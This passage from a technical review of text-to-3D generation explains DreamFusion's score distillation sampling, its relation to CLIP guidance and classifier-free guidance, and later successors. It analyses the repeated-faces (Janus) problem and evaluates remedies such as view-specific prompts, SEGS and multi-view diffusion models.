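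Models that search for videos by text show a similar weakness. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) tested models that, like CLIP, embed text and visual material, but process whole clips and build on the newer Qwen and InternVL models. A model that is sensitive to the order of events should score much lower when the clips run backwards. On the CiA-Charades test set, the InternVL-based model scored 54.8 with the original clips and 50.1 with the reversed ones. After training aimed at the order of events, it scored 65.3 and 43.2, widening the gap from about 5 points to 22.

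## DreamFusion: replacing CLIP with a diffusion model

Make-A-Video could learn movement because real video is plentiful, but in 2022 there was no comparable supply of captioned 3D models. Producing better 3D objects therefore required a better image model to guide the optimization. Poole and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on Dream Fields, released DreamFusion that September. Like Dream Fields, it fits a radiance field to a caption by rendering the field from random cameras, but it uses Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, for guidance instead of CLIP.

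The exchange needed a new kind of loss, because Imagen predicts the noise in a picture and does not give the picture a score.

### From predicted noise to a change in the object

The new method is score distillation sampling (SDS). At each step, the program renders a picture $x=I(\theta,p)$, picks a random noise level $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$z_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$$

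The frozen network, with weights $\phi$, receives the noisy picture, the caption $y$ and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The program subtracts the true noise, which it knows because it added it, and passes the difference through the renderer to the object's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,p}\Big[k(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

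Here $k(t)$ is a fixed weight for each noise level. Poole and colleagues used $\sigma_t^2$, though equal weights worked about as well.

Suppose the caption is "a squirrel" and the render shows a brown lump. Under enough noise the lump could pass for a squirrel, so the network's guess at the clean picture, $\hat x$, may have the beginnings of ears and a tail. Removing the predicted noise from $z_t$ gives that guess, and a little algebra gives its difference from the render:

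$$\hat x-x=-\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\big(\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\big)$$

Apart from its sign and scale, the difference between the two noises is therefore the change that would turn the render into the network's guess, and each step moves the object a little towards that guess. Steps at high noise mostly change the overall form, because the noise hides everything except the rough layout. Steps at low noise change the details.

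DreamFusion uses only the first stage of Imagen, which works on 64×64-pixel images. A run of 15,000 steps takes about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips, with the time split evenly between rendering and running the diffusion model. The small images reduce the computation needed, but the objects lack fine detail.

### Leaving out the network's Jacobian

Poole and colleagues first tried something more obvious, which was to reuse the loss that trains a diffusion model. They froze the network and changed the picture to minimize $\|\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. By the chain rule, and with the constants absorbed into $k(t)$, the gradient is

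$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[k(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\phi}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

This did not produce realistic pictures even when the program optimized the pixels of a flat image directly. The extra factor, $\partial\epsilon_\phi/\partial z_t$, is the network's Jacobian, which describes how the predicted noise changes with the noisy picture. Computing the Jacobian requires backpropagating through the whole network, and it is poorly conditioned at low noise levels. The optimization worked when DreamFusion left it out.

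Deleting a factor from a derivative usually leaves something that is no longer the gradient of any sensible loss. In this case it is the gradient of a different one. Adding random noise to one render gives a cloud of possible noisy pictures, with density $q(z_t\mid x)$. The diffusion model has its own density for noisy pictures that fit the caption, $p_\phi(z_t\mid y)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

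$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\log q(z_t\mid x)-\log p_\phi(z_t\mid y)\big]$$

The average of the first term depends only on the width of the cloud, so it stays constant when the render changes. For the second term, the network's prediction already supplies the slope of the log density, because $\nabla_{z_t}\log p_\phi(z_t\mid y)\approx-\epsilon_\phi/\sigma_t$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

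The network's output is a derivative here, so the calculation never differentiates the network. The true noise averages to zero, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtraction also makes the estimates vary much less, because the predicted noise is usually close to the true noise. Weighting the noise levels by $k(t)\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ then gives the SDS formula.

This loss pulls the render towards a peak of the density, and a peak can look unlike a typical picture. In pure static, for example, each of the 12,288 colour values in a 64-by-64 picture is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable picture is uniform grey, but almost every sample lies about $\sqrt{12288}\approx111$ units away from it. Poole and colleagues suspect that this pull towards peaks is why their results are often too smooth and differ little between random seeds.

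### Score Jacobian Chaining

A second group reached almost the same update by another route. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Score Jacobian Chaining*, began with the assumption that a 3D object is as probable as its renders are on average. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so they maximized the latter, a lower bound whose gradient follows from the chain rule:

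$$\nabla_\theta\log\tilde p(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{poses}}\Big[\nabla_x\log p(x)\;\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

The diffusion model supplies the first factor and the renderer supplies the second. There is no network Jacobian to omit, because none appears.

The difficulty is that a diffusion model has only seen noisy pictures, while a render is clean. Yeh and colleagues gave a model trained on faces a clean picture of an orange blob on a grey background. Its output had sharp artifacts and looked even less like a face. When they added noise to the blob first, the model merged it into a face. Their method therefore adds noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to the render and averages over many samples. With $D$ for the denoised picture, the estimated slope is

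$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\frac{D(x+\sigma\epsilon;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

The numerator is the step from the render to the model's guess at the clean picture, the same step that DreamFusion takes.

This experiment is also relevant to CLIP, which has to score half-formed renders without added noise. Noise hides many of the differences between a render and a photograph, so a diffusion model probably has to extrapolate less than CLIP does.

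The work by Yeh and colleagues was only partly independent of DreamFusion, because they read that paper before submitting their own and adopted its random choice of noise levels and its view-specific prompts. Google had not released Imagen, so they used Stable Diffusion. They stored the object in a voxel grid. Judged by eye, their objects were often better than those from an unofficial version of DreamFusion that also used Stable Diffusion, although the results of both methods varied from run to run.

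The grid could also fill with haze, as in Dream Fields, so a diffusion model evidently does not prevent haze by itself. The program therefore penalizes small densities, weakly at first and then twenty times as strongly. The depth maps were cloudy when the penalty was too weak, and no meaningful object formed when it was too strong.

### The term missing from CLIP's score

It helps to ask what CLIP would measure if it were perfect. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derives the best possible score for a loss in which the model must pick the matching item out of a random set. For a caption $y$ and candidate images $x$, the exponential of that score is proportional to

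$$\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

This is how many times more common the image is among images with that caption than among all images. The loss does not fix the score completely. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes the ideal score as the logarithm of this ratio plus a free term that depends only on the condition, which here is the caption. In the half of CLIP's loss that picks a caption for an image, the free term can depend only on the image. A score that is ideal for both halves can therefore include only a constant $C$:

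$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)+C$$

Moving $\log p(x)$ to the other side gives

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}+\log p(x)-C$$

A text-to-image generator should make the left side large. CLIP supplies the first term on the right but not $\log p(x)$, which measures how likely the image is regardless of its caption. The table uses invented densities, relative to that of an ordinary rooster photograph, to show how much leaving out this term can matter.

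| Picture, for the caption "a rooster" | $p(x)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a rooster | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Red haze with feathers and three combs | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 |

The ideal CLIP score is higher for the haze than for the photograph. Images like the haze are extremely rare, but when they occur, the caption is especially likely to mention a rooster. A likelihood would be a hundred million times higher for the photograph.

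Real CLIP models can also misestimate the ratio for images unlike their training data. The adversarial images in FuseDream look more like this kind of error.

Yeh and colleagues likewise say that CLIP-guided results look abstract because CLIP is not a generative model. Kamata, Sakuma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Instruct 3D-to-3D* that Dream Fields can "cheat the similarity" in CLIP's feature space because nothing else requires the scene to be realistic. Their system edits an existing radiance field with a diffusion model that also receives a render of the original scene. They compared its loss with those of CLIP-NeRF and DreamFusion on the same kind of voxel grid, changing only the loss and the prompt wording.

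The CLIP loss edited synthetic objects fairly cleanly but made scenes from real photographs noisy. DreamFusion's loss turned the same real scenes into completely different ones. Kamata and colleagues' loss gave the best average image quality on an automatic measure, over ten edits with 100 renders each. The noisy results fit the idea that CLIP lacks an image likelihood term. But a likelihood term alone does not make a good edit. The diffusion losses also differed from each other, because only one of them used the original scene.

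### Guidance and the return of the caption term

In practice, DreamFusion does not follow $\log p(x\mid y)$ alone. Like most text-to-image systems, it uses classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the caption. As *VividDreamer* (2024) explains, an older form of guidance needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Classifier-free guidance instead trains one diffusion model to predict noise both with and without a caption, and then exaggerates the difference:

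$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-w\,\epsilon_\phi(z_t;t)$$

Replacing each prediction by the slope it represents gives

$$-\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma_t}\approx(1+w)\nabla\log p(z_t\mid y)-w\,\nabla\log p(z_t)$$

By Bayes' rule, $\log p(z_t\mid y)=\log p(z_t)+\log p(y\mid z_t)-\log p(y)$. The last term does not depend on the picture, so

$$-\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma_t}\approx\nabla\log p(z_t)+(1+w)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid z_t)$$

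The first part is the image term, which pulls towards likely pictures regardless of the caption. The second is the caption term, whose slope equals that of $\log p(z_t\mid y)-\log p(z_t)$, the log ratio that an ideal CLIP score estimates, but for noisy pictures. DreamFusion sets $w$ to 100, compared with about 5 to 30 in ordinary image generation, so the caption term has 101 times the weight of the image term.

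A picture reduced to one number shows the effect. Suppose redness runs from 0 to 1 and has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.4 and variance 0.04 among all pictures. Among pictures of strawberries, the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.02. Ignoring the added noise, the guided objective is highest where

$$(1+w)\,\frac{x-0.6}{0.02}=w\,\frac{x-0.4}{0.04}$$

| Guidance weight $w$ | Redness the optimizer aims for |
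|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 7.5 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| Caption term alone | 0.80 |

Without guidance, the optimizer's target is a typical strawberry picture. At $w=100$, the target is a redness that only unusually red strawberry pictures reach, and the caption term alone would give almost exactly the same target. If both groups had the same variance, the target would be $0.6+0.2w$, which is far outside the possible range at $w=100$, and the optimizer would push the colour to its limit. Poole and colleagues suggest that their radiance field tolerates such strong guidance because its network cannot output a colour outside the allowed range.

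DreamFusion used a large guidance weight because smaller ones gave overly smooth results. Experiments by Yeh and colleagues on 2D images show why. With random noise levels and a model trained on faces without captions, the optimizer converged on average faces, and a model of bedrooms gave a blur with no content. With Stable Diffusion, the pictures were blurry at a guidance scale of 3 and crisp at 10. Strongly enforcing a specific enough caption leaves fewer different pictures to average over. *Adversarial Score Distillation* (2023) shows over-smoothed pictures at a scale of 7.5 and oversaturated ones at 100. It also points out that the derivation of SDS assumes the plain noise prediction, while the program uses the guided one, so the KL divergence only partly describes what DreamFusion minimizes.

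McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions*, found that at high guidance, keeping only the caption term gave very similar results. They attribute the problem to the prediction made without a caption. The caption term moves the render away from what that prediction describes and towards what the caption describes. That prediction should therefore describe the current render, but it describes pictures of any subject, with low contrast and some geometric flaws. Moving away from those pictures can add contrast to a render that already had enough.

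### Is the image term what made the difference?

If the caption term supplies nearly all of the useful gradient, CLIP's lack of a likelihood cannot be the only reason DreamFusion improved on it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the caption term's contribution directly in *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation*. They split the gradient slightly differently, into the plain SDS part, which follows $\log p(x\mid y)$, and $w$ times the caption term. The plain part failed to produce an object by itself, but the caption term worked alone, and they made it a separate method.

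Thirty people compared its results with those of DreamFusion and Magic3D, a 2022 successor that adds a high-resolution mesh stage.

| | Share of 2,289 votes (%) | R-Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 30.3 | 73.1 |
| Magic3D | 10.3 | 74.1 |
| Caption term alone | 59.4 | 81.8 |

The votes do not isolate the effect of the loss, because Yu and colleagues took the DreamFusion objects from its website but made their own with newer diffusion models and a mesh stage that used 512 by 512 pixel images. The failure of the plain part is better evidence here, because it shows that a full conditional likelihood was not enough on its own to guide the optimizer.

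CLIP also estimates something like the caption term but did much worse, and several differences between the two estimates could help explain why. The diffusion model compares two predictions about a noisy picture, and it was trained on pictures at every noise level, whereas CLIP receives a clean render unlike its training images. The diffusion model also outputs its direction for every pixel, while CLIP's direction comes from backpropagating through the encoder, which is how adversarial patterns arise. Finally, a network that must reconstruct whole pictures has to represent where the parts go, but CLIP only has to recognize which caption fits.

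Yu and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. *Noise-Free Score Distillation* (2023) reports that the caption term has little correlation with the added noise and is strongest in the parts of the image that the caption describes, which suggests that it carries useful spatial information. CLIP also gives better results on 2D images after adversarial fine-tuning. Since that training does not turn CLIP's score into a likelihood, the improvement suggests that the quality of the caption term matters.

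The image term may still have an indirect effect after it is removed. The caption term is the difference between two predictions from a network that learned what images look like, so it also reflects that knowledge. When Yu and colleagues used the caption term to optimize flat images, they got artifacts, which they suspect the radiance field and the many camera angles suppress in 3D.

### The same radiance field with CLIP and with Imagen

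DreamFusion used a better radiance field than Dream Fields, so comparing the two systems directly would have mixed the effect of the loss with that of the representation. Poole and colleagues therefore rebuilt Dream Fields on DreamFusion's radiance field. The table shows R-Precision scores under CLIP B/32 next to scores for the textureless renders under the larger L/14.

| | CLIP B/32, colour (%) | CLIP B/32, textureless (%) | CLIP L/14, textureless (%) |
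|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 77.1 | – | – |
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 78.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| DreamFusion | 75.1 | 42.5 | 58.5 |

With colour, the rebuilt Dream Fields scores slightly higher than DreamFusion and the photographs. Without colour, CLIP L/14 picks the right caption for 1.4% of the rebuilt Dream Fields objects, compared with 58.5% of DreamFusion's and 0.65% for random guessing. L/14 recognizes more of DreamFusion's grey shapes than the smaller B/32 does, but almost no more of those from Dream Fields, so a weak ranking model cannot explain why the rebuilt version scored near chance.

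The colour column is biased in favour of CLIP, because Dream Fields optimized against a closely related CLIP model. The textureless columns are probably biased the other way, because DreamFusion used textureless renders during optimization, though it scored them with Imagen rather than CLIP. The description of the rebuilt Dream Fields mentions the shared radiance field but not whether it also used textureless renders, random lighting or view-specific prompts. If it used none of them, the 57-point gap comes from the difference in loss and these techniques together.

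### What shading and textureless renders added

The measures depend on a change to the radiance field. An ordinary one stores the finished colour of each point, with any shadows included. DreamFusion stores the colour of the material, $\rho$, and computes the shading. The surface normal $n$ points in the direction in which density falls fastest. If $l$ is the direction to a light of colour $\ell_\rho$, and $\ell_a$ is the ambient light, the colour of a point is

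$$c=\rho\,\big(\ell_\rho\max(0,\,n\cdot l)+\ell_a\big)$$

At each step, DreamFusion places the light at a random position, usually on the camera's side of the object. Shading on real relief changes as the light moves, but shadows painted on a flat surface do not, so random lighting favors real relief over painted shadows.

DreamFusion makes some renders textureless, setting $\rho$ to white everywhere, to stop the optimizer from drawing the scene on flat geometry. Without its colours, a flat board with a squirrel painted on it renders as an almost uniform grey sheet, which matches the caption badly. Text2Mesh and AvatarCLIP had already used textureless renders with CLIP. After the first 1,000 steps, 37.5% of DreamFusion's renders are textureless, 37.5% show the material colour under a light, and 25% show the colour without shading.

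The ablation adds these measures one at a time, always with the diffusion loss. The pictures show a bulldog in a black pirate hat.

| Version (each line adds to the one above) | Shape of the bulldog |
|---|---|
| Diffusion loss and a wide range of cameras | Several faces on flat geometry |
| View-specific prompts | Better overall, but with a very rough surface |
| Random lighting | Better again, though dark areas such as the hat stay rough |
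| Textureless renders | Smoother, with the skull and crossbones carved into the hat |

Replacing CLIP was not enough to produce a good shape. The first version, guided by Imagen, still produced a flat dog with several faces, the same kinds of fault that CLIP-guided systems had. R-Precision on textureless renders rose with each addition, and on fully shaded renders it rose by 12.5 points overall.

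The first version scored highest on plain colour renders. None of these runs had optimized against CLIP, so overfitting to CLIP cannot explain the high score, and judging colour renders was itself misleading.

The carved emblem illustrates a drawback of textureless renders. A skull and crossbones on a hat is normally painted on, but the program also optimizes the plain grey shape to match the caption, and that shape can only show an emblem in relief. Text2Mesh had produced a hollow bat emblem for much the same reason.

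DreamFusion did not test CLIP with all of these measures. Its ablation shows that shading, prompts and textureless renders were necessary for good geometry under the diffusion loss, but not how much they would have helped under CLIP guidance. Textureless renders did help in AvatarCLIP, which used CLIP guidance, but this is only partial evidence because AvatarCLIP started from a ready-made body.

DreamFusion also kept several safeguards similar to those in Dream Fields and Lee and Chang. It penalizes opacity along each ray, confines the object to a sphere, and starts with a small ball of density at the centre so that matter does not collect in front of the cameras. A new rule stops the optimizer from turning surfaces away from the camera to darken the shading. Some runs still ended with the whole scene painted on a flat surface. Poole and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because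 many different 3D scenes give identical pictures, and they suggest that it may need prior knowledge of 3D shape.

### Variational score distillation

Most early successors tried to reduce the smoothing and saturation. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, replaced the single object in SDS with a distribution of objects that could all fit the caption. Their method, variational score distillation, keeps up to four objects as samples from it. Its gradient is

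$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,p}\Big[k(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon_\psi(z_t;y,t,p)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

This method subtracts $\epsilon_\psi$, the noise predicted by a second network, instead of the true noise $\epsilon$ that SDS subtracts. The second network is a lightly modified copy of the diffusion model that keeps training on renders of the current objects. The difference between the two networks' predictions shows how the renders differ from the images the diffusion model would generate. If the distribution shrinks to a single object, the variational formula reduces to SDS.

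The second network also addresses the flaw that McAllister and colleagues identified in SDS, because it models the current renders more accurately than a prediction without a caption does. With it, the guidance weight could fall from 100 to 7.5, the usual value for generating images. To test the loss without 3D, Wang and colleagues also optimized flat images. SDS did badly at both weights, while their method produced realistic images at 7.5.

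Variational score distillation mostly improved appearance. It added no more detail than SDS when refining a mesh's geometry, so ProlificDreamer used SDS, which takes less compute, for the shape and the new method for the texture. The paper suggests that the mesh may have been too coarse to show a difference. Some objects also still had faces on several sides. Training the second network is slow as well, and Yu and colleagues report eight hours per object, compared with one hour for their own method.

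McAllister and colleagues describe the current render's flaws in words and use the diffusion model's prediction for that description where SDS uses the prediction without a caption. This produced results of comparable quality to variational score distillation with less computation, since there is no second network to train.

*RecDreamer* (2025) modifies score distillation to make an object's views more consistent, and *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) applies techniques from image generation to score distillation.

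### Training on 3D data, and what is left of CLIP

Other groups went back to 3D data, which Poole and colleagues had avoided because there were no large captioned collections of it and no efficient diffusion models for it. Objaverse, a large collection of annotated 3D models, appeared a few months after DreamFusion. MVDream, from 2023, still used score distillation, but its diffusion model was trained on several views of each synthetic object at once. Like CLIP-Forge, generators that learn directly from 3D objects need no optimization loop, but they can draw on far more varied shapes than the 13 categories CLIP-Forge used.

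After these changes, CLIP still had smaller roles, including encoding the caption. Stable Diffusion, which guides both Score Jacobian Chaining and ProlificDreamer, uses a CLIP text encoder. DreamFusion contains no part of CLIP, because Imagen encodes captions with T5-XXL, a language model trained on text. Encoding captions is much less demanding than guiding an object. The encoder only has to give different captions usefully different embeddings, and the diffusion model learns from images what each one should look like. No optimizer searches for pictures that exploit the encoder's mistakes, although the diffusion model may still have difficulty recovering a distinction that the encoder misses.

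CLIP's other remaining use is scoring outputs, often after further training. The CLIP-based 3DGen-Score (2025) also served as a reward for MVDream, though the diffusion model still provided most of the guidance. Preference Score Distillation (2026) likewise guides 3D generation with a learned preference score for images. Unmodified CLIP similarity is mostly used after generation, as in the 2025 evaluation of ITS3D.

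## Repeated faces and sides, before and after diffusion models

Repeated views appeared in CLIP-guided objects and later in DreamFusion, which doesn't use CLIP for guidance. When Poole and colleagues ran DreamFusion without its extra measures, it generated a bulldog with several faces. Researchers now usually call this artifact the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report it in a large share of the objects tested.

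### One caption for every camera

Dream Fields compares the picture from every camera with the same caption. Jain and colleagues list this as a limitation because it can repeat patterns on several sides of an object, and they suggest changing the caption with the camera's position. Lee and Chang refer to the same failure when they discuss the misshapen cats and zebras from all the systems they compared, and they suspect the guidance model is the cause.

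But the objective itself favours repeated faces, even when the scores are reasonable. Suppose the caption is "a cat" and CLIP gives two finished objects the following scores, which are invented:

| Camera | True cat | Cat with a face on every side |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Left side | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Right side | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Back | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The true cat scores lower from behind because a furry back could belong to several other animals, while its face is clearly a cat's. The program maximizes the mean score, which is 0.03 higher for the cat with four faces. The mean cannot exceed the score of the best single picture of a cat, and an object comes closest to this limit by resembling that picture from every camera. A video can likewise raise its mean score by repeating its best frame.

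Storing the object as one radiance field or mesh guarantees that all the pictures show the same solid object, but that object can still be a cat with four faces. Two faces a quarter-turn apart hardly interfere with each other, because a camera directly in front of one sees the other edge-on.

The objective also doesn't mark any side as the front. When the cameras are spread evenly around the object and share one caption, rotating the object about its vertical axis doesn't change the mean CLIP score. At the start, every camera faces a similar haze, and each camera's gradient pushes the object toward whatever would be most recognizable as a cat from that angle. A realistic cat has a face on only one side, but nothing in the CLIP score prevents faces from forming on the others. Restricting the cameras to a narrow range would leave fewer sides to fill, but it produces flat, billboard-like shapes.

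### CLIP-NeRF's test on two cars

In the CLIP-NeRF paper, Wang and colleagues tested how much CLIP's image embeddings depend on viewpoint. They chose two cars at random and sampled 144 views from the upper hemisphere, combining 12 horizontal angles with 12 vertical ones. They measured the cosine distance between pictures of the same car from different views and between pictures of the two cars from the same view.

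The two cars differed only modestly, but their CLIP embeddings were further apart than those of one car seen from very different viewpoints. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP can support 3D work, and note that DietNeRF's developers had observed something similar.

Pure CLIP guidance depends on an object's embedding staying similar across viewpoints, so that one caption is a reasonable target for every camera. If the rear of a car had an embedding close to that of some other object, optimizing the rear views would push the shape towards a different result than optimizing the front views.

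But the same stability removes most of the penalty for a feature on the wrong side. If the front and rear of a car have similar embeddings, replacing the rear with a second front barely changes the score. An encoder that ignored viewpoint would give the true cat and the cat with four faces the same mean score, and the result would depend on which shape the optimizer reached more easily. In the invented example, CLIP is slightly sensitive to viewpoint and favours the front, so the cat with four faces gets the higher mean score.

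The test is too small to show how general the effect is. The 144 views give 10,296 pairs for each car, but the test includes only two cars. A car's front and rear look more alike than a cat's, so animals might give a different result. Any difference in colour between the two cars would also have added to the distance between them.

The test also compares pictures with other pictures, while a text-to-3D system compares pictures with a caption. Let $e_f$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the front and back views and $u$ that of the caption, all scaled to length 1. Then

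$$|e_f\cdot u-e_b\cdot u|\;\le\;\|e_f-e_b\|=\sqrt{2\,(1-e_f\cdot e_b)}$$

A caption can match one side of an object much better than another even when the image embedding changes little between views. If the embeddings of the front and back had a similarity of 0.9, their scores for the caption could still differ by up to 0.45, which is more than most CLIP scores for a matching caption.

### Why diffusion models repeat faces too

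In score distillation, each step moves the render towards the diffusion model's estimate of a clean picture. An ordinary text-to-image model makes this estimate from the noisy render and the caption, without the camera position. Ideally, the estimate is an average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy render, weighted by their probability. If most training photographs show an animal from the front, front views get most of the weight.

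The table uses invented numbers for a camera behind a half-formed pug. The second column gives the ratio of front views to back views among the pictures that match the caption. The third shows how much better the noisy render fits a back view than a front view.

| Caption and noise | Front : back in the model | Render fits a back view better by | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a pug", high noise | 8 : 1 | 2 times | 4 : 1 for a front |
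| "a pug", low noise | 8 : 1 | 100 times | 12.5 : 1 for a back |
| "a pug, back view", high noise | 1 : 2 | 2 times | 4 : 1 for a back |

The diffusion model can recognize a back view when the render has little noise, but at high noise levels it mostly predicts a face. Score distillation determines the object's overall shape at these high noise levels. Once traces of a face appear on the back, the next noisy render matches a front view better, which makes the model even more likely to predict a face again.

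In *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in the training data. They drew 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and labeled them as front, side or back views with a CLIP-based classifier. Front views were clearly the most common. They also classified the model's predictions during 3D optimization and again found too many front views. They conclude that spreading the cameras more evenly cannot fix the problem, because the model can predict a front view even when the camera is behind the object.

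These counts support the explanation, but their exact proportions are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call the LAION-2B count a small pilot study, and they discarded images the classifier was unsure about, which would have raised the share of fronts if faces are easier to classify than backs. They also derive how the proportions in a training set can carry over into a diffusion model's predictions, but they warn that the derivation does not prove a viewpoint bias.

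### Adding the view to the caption

Jain and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, which is to add words such as "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the caption, depending on the camera's position. This fixes which side is the front, so turning the object now changes the objective's value. AvatarCLIP did something similar with CLIP, and DreamFusion did it with Imagen.

The added words help only if they outweigh the preference for a face. In the cat example, a face on the back scores 0.06 higher than the true back, so "back view" must shift the difference by more than 0.06. With a diffusion model, the words must change the ratio of fronts to backs, as in the last row of the pug table. Web captions probably rarely mention the viewpoint, so the real shift may be much smaller than the table's.

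The labels are also coarse. In *Consistent3D*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rendered views from 12 cameras per step and chose among three labels. They found that faces could still repeat because cameras at different angles shared the same guidance. They divided the circle into four ranges to match the prompts and spread the cameras evenly within each range. This reduced the problem, though they give no count of repeated faces.

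*Consistent3D* also replaces the random noise of score distillation with one fixed noise pattern and follows a deterministic path from more noise to less. Wu and colleagues prove that if this optimization converges, then for any camera pose $p$ there is a real image $x^*$ with

$$\|I(\theta,p)-x^*\|=O(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the two noise levels in each step. (The proof assumes that a small change in the diffusion model's input causes only a limited change in its output.) Every view of the object should therefore be close to some realistic picture. But $x^*$ can be a different picture for each pose, and the theorem doesn't require these pictures to show different sides of one animal. A pug with two faces could satisfy it from the front and from the back, since each of those views on its own looks like a pug.

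### Correcting the model's guess

Other methods leave the diffusion model unchanged and correct its predictions. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier ones, D-SDS and Perp-Neg. D-SDS adjusts both the prompt and the predicted direction to reduce the bias. Perp-Neg changes how the program uses negative prompts, which describe what the picture should not show. Neither method supplies an example of what the back of the object should look like.

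Zhang and colleagues' method, SEGS, supplies such examples. For each object, Stable Diffusion generates 20 pictures from a prompt such as "pug, back view". SEGS keeps the three that CLIP scores highest for that text and records the values inside one of the diffusion model's attention layers, which describe roughly where the parts of the object are. It then compresses these values to 64 numbers per location with principal component analysis.

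During 3D optimization, the program extracts the same kind of values $G$ from the current noisy render $z_t$ and compares them with the values $S_1,\dots,S_k$ from the $k=3$ examples. It then adds a correction to the predicted noise:

$$E=\frac1k\sum_{n=1}^{k}\operatorname{mean}\big[(G-S_n)^2\big],\qquad \hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\phi+\lambda\,\nabla_{z_t}E$$

Denoising subtracts the predicted noise, so the correction moves the picture towards the layout of a back view. The weight $\lambda$ falls as the renders improve. For a running corgi, the correction first had a visible effect at about 11.5, and the object collapsed at 800. A second check discards the model's guess when its CLIP similarity to the view-specific prompt is too low. This check did little on its own but removed some remaining faces when combined with the correction.

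Zhang and colleagues looked at each object from several angles and counted it as a failure if any view other than the front had a duplicated or misplaced facial feature. They also computed a view score, the average CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100) between renders from four sides and the bare phrases "front view", "side view" and "back view". LucidDreamer is a later score distillation system.

| System | Objects with the fault (%) | With SEGS (%) | View score | With SEGS |
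|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 72.7 | 63.6 | 32.85 | 33.29 |
| Magic3D | 68.2 | 56.4 | 32.17 | 32.85 |
| LucidDreamer | 58.1 | 48.4 | 30.16 | 30.95 |

The method removed between 12% and 17% of the failures. Each drop is less than two standard errors if the two sets of objects are independent, but failures fell in all three comparisons. The paper reports 124 prompts, which fits the LucidDreamer percentages (72 and 60 objects). The other four percentages are not possible with 124 objects and correspond to 80, 70, 75 and 62 out of 110. Zhang and colleagues judged the renders themselves, which could have biased borderline cases.

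The view score rose with each correction, but it ranks the three original systems in the wrong order. DreamFusion has the most repeated faces but the highest score, while LucidDreamer has the fewest repeated faces but the lowest score. The score is a poor way to compare the systems because their renders differ in other ways that may affect CLIP similarity.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues used DreamFusion to generate a corgi puppy five times with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion. All five puppies had the fault with version 1.4, and three did with version 2.1. SEGS reduced these counts to two and one. Across the experiments, the remaining failures often had traces of eyes, ears or a snout at angles between the front and the side. The examples in SEGS cover only the back, so they provide little guidance at those angles.

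### Models that know about the other sides

A text-to-image model treats each render as a separate picture. For renders $x_1,\dots,x_K$ from $K$ cameras, the program in effect tries to raise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(x_i\mid y)$$

and four pictures of faces can each have a high probability. A multi-view diffusion model instead learns how likely the pictures are as a set, $p(x_1,\dots,x_K\mid y)$, with the cameras in a known arrangement around the object. Among real cats, four faces at quarter-turns practically never occur together, so the set is improbable even though each picture is ordinary.

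MVDream follows this approach by fine-tuning an image model on sets of views of the same object and changing its attention layers so that they exchange information between views. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 3D collections used for training often consist of stylized or synthetic objects, which can weaken textures and make the model less able to handle unusual subjects.

Zero-1-to-3 takes one picture of an object and a camera movement, and generates the view from the new position. *MetaDreamer* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to build a shape before adding detail. The program first generates a front picture from the caption, and Zero-1-to-3 guides the other sides for 300 steps. An ordinary text-to-image model then refines the object for 1,000 steps. The whole process takes 20 minutes.

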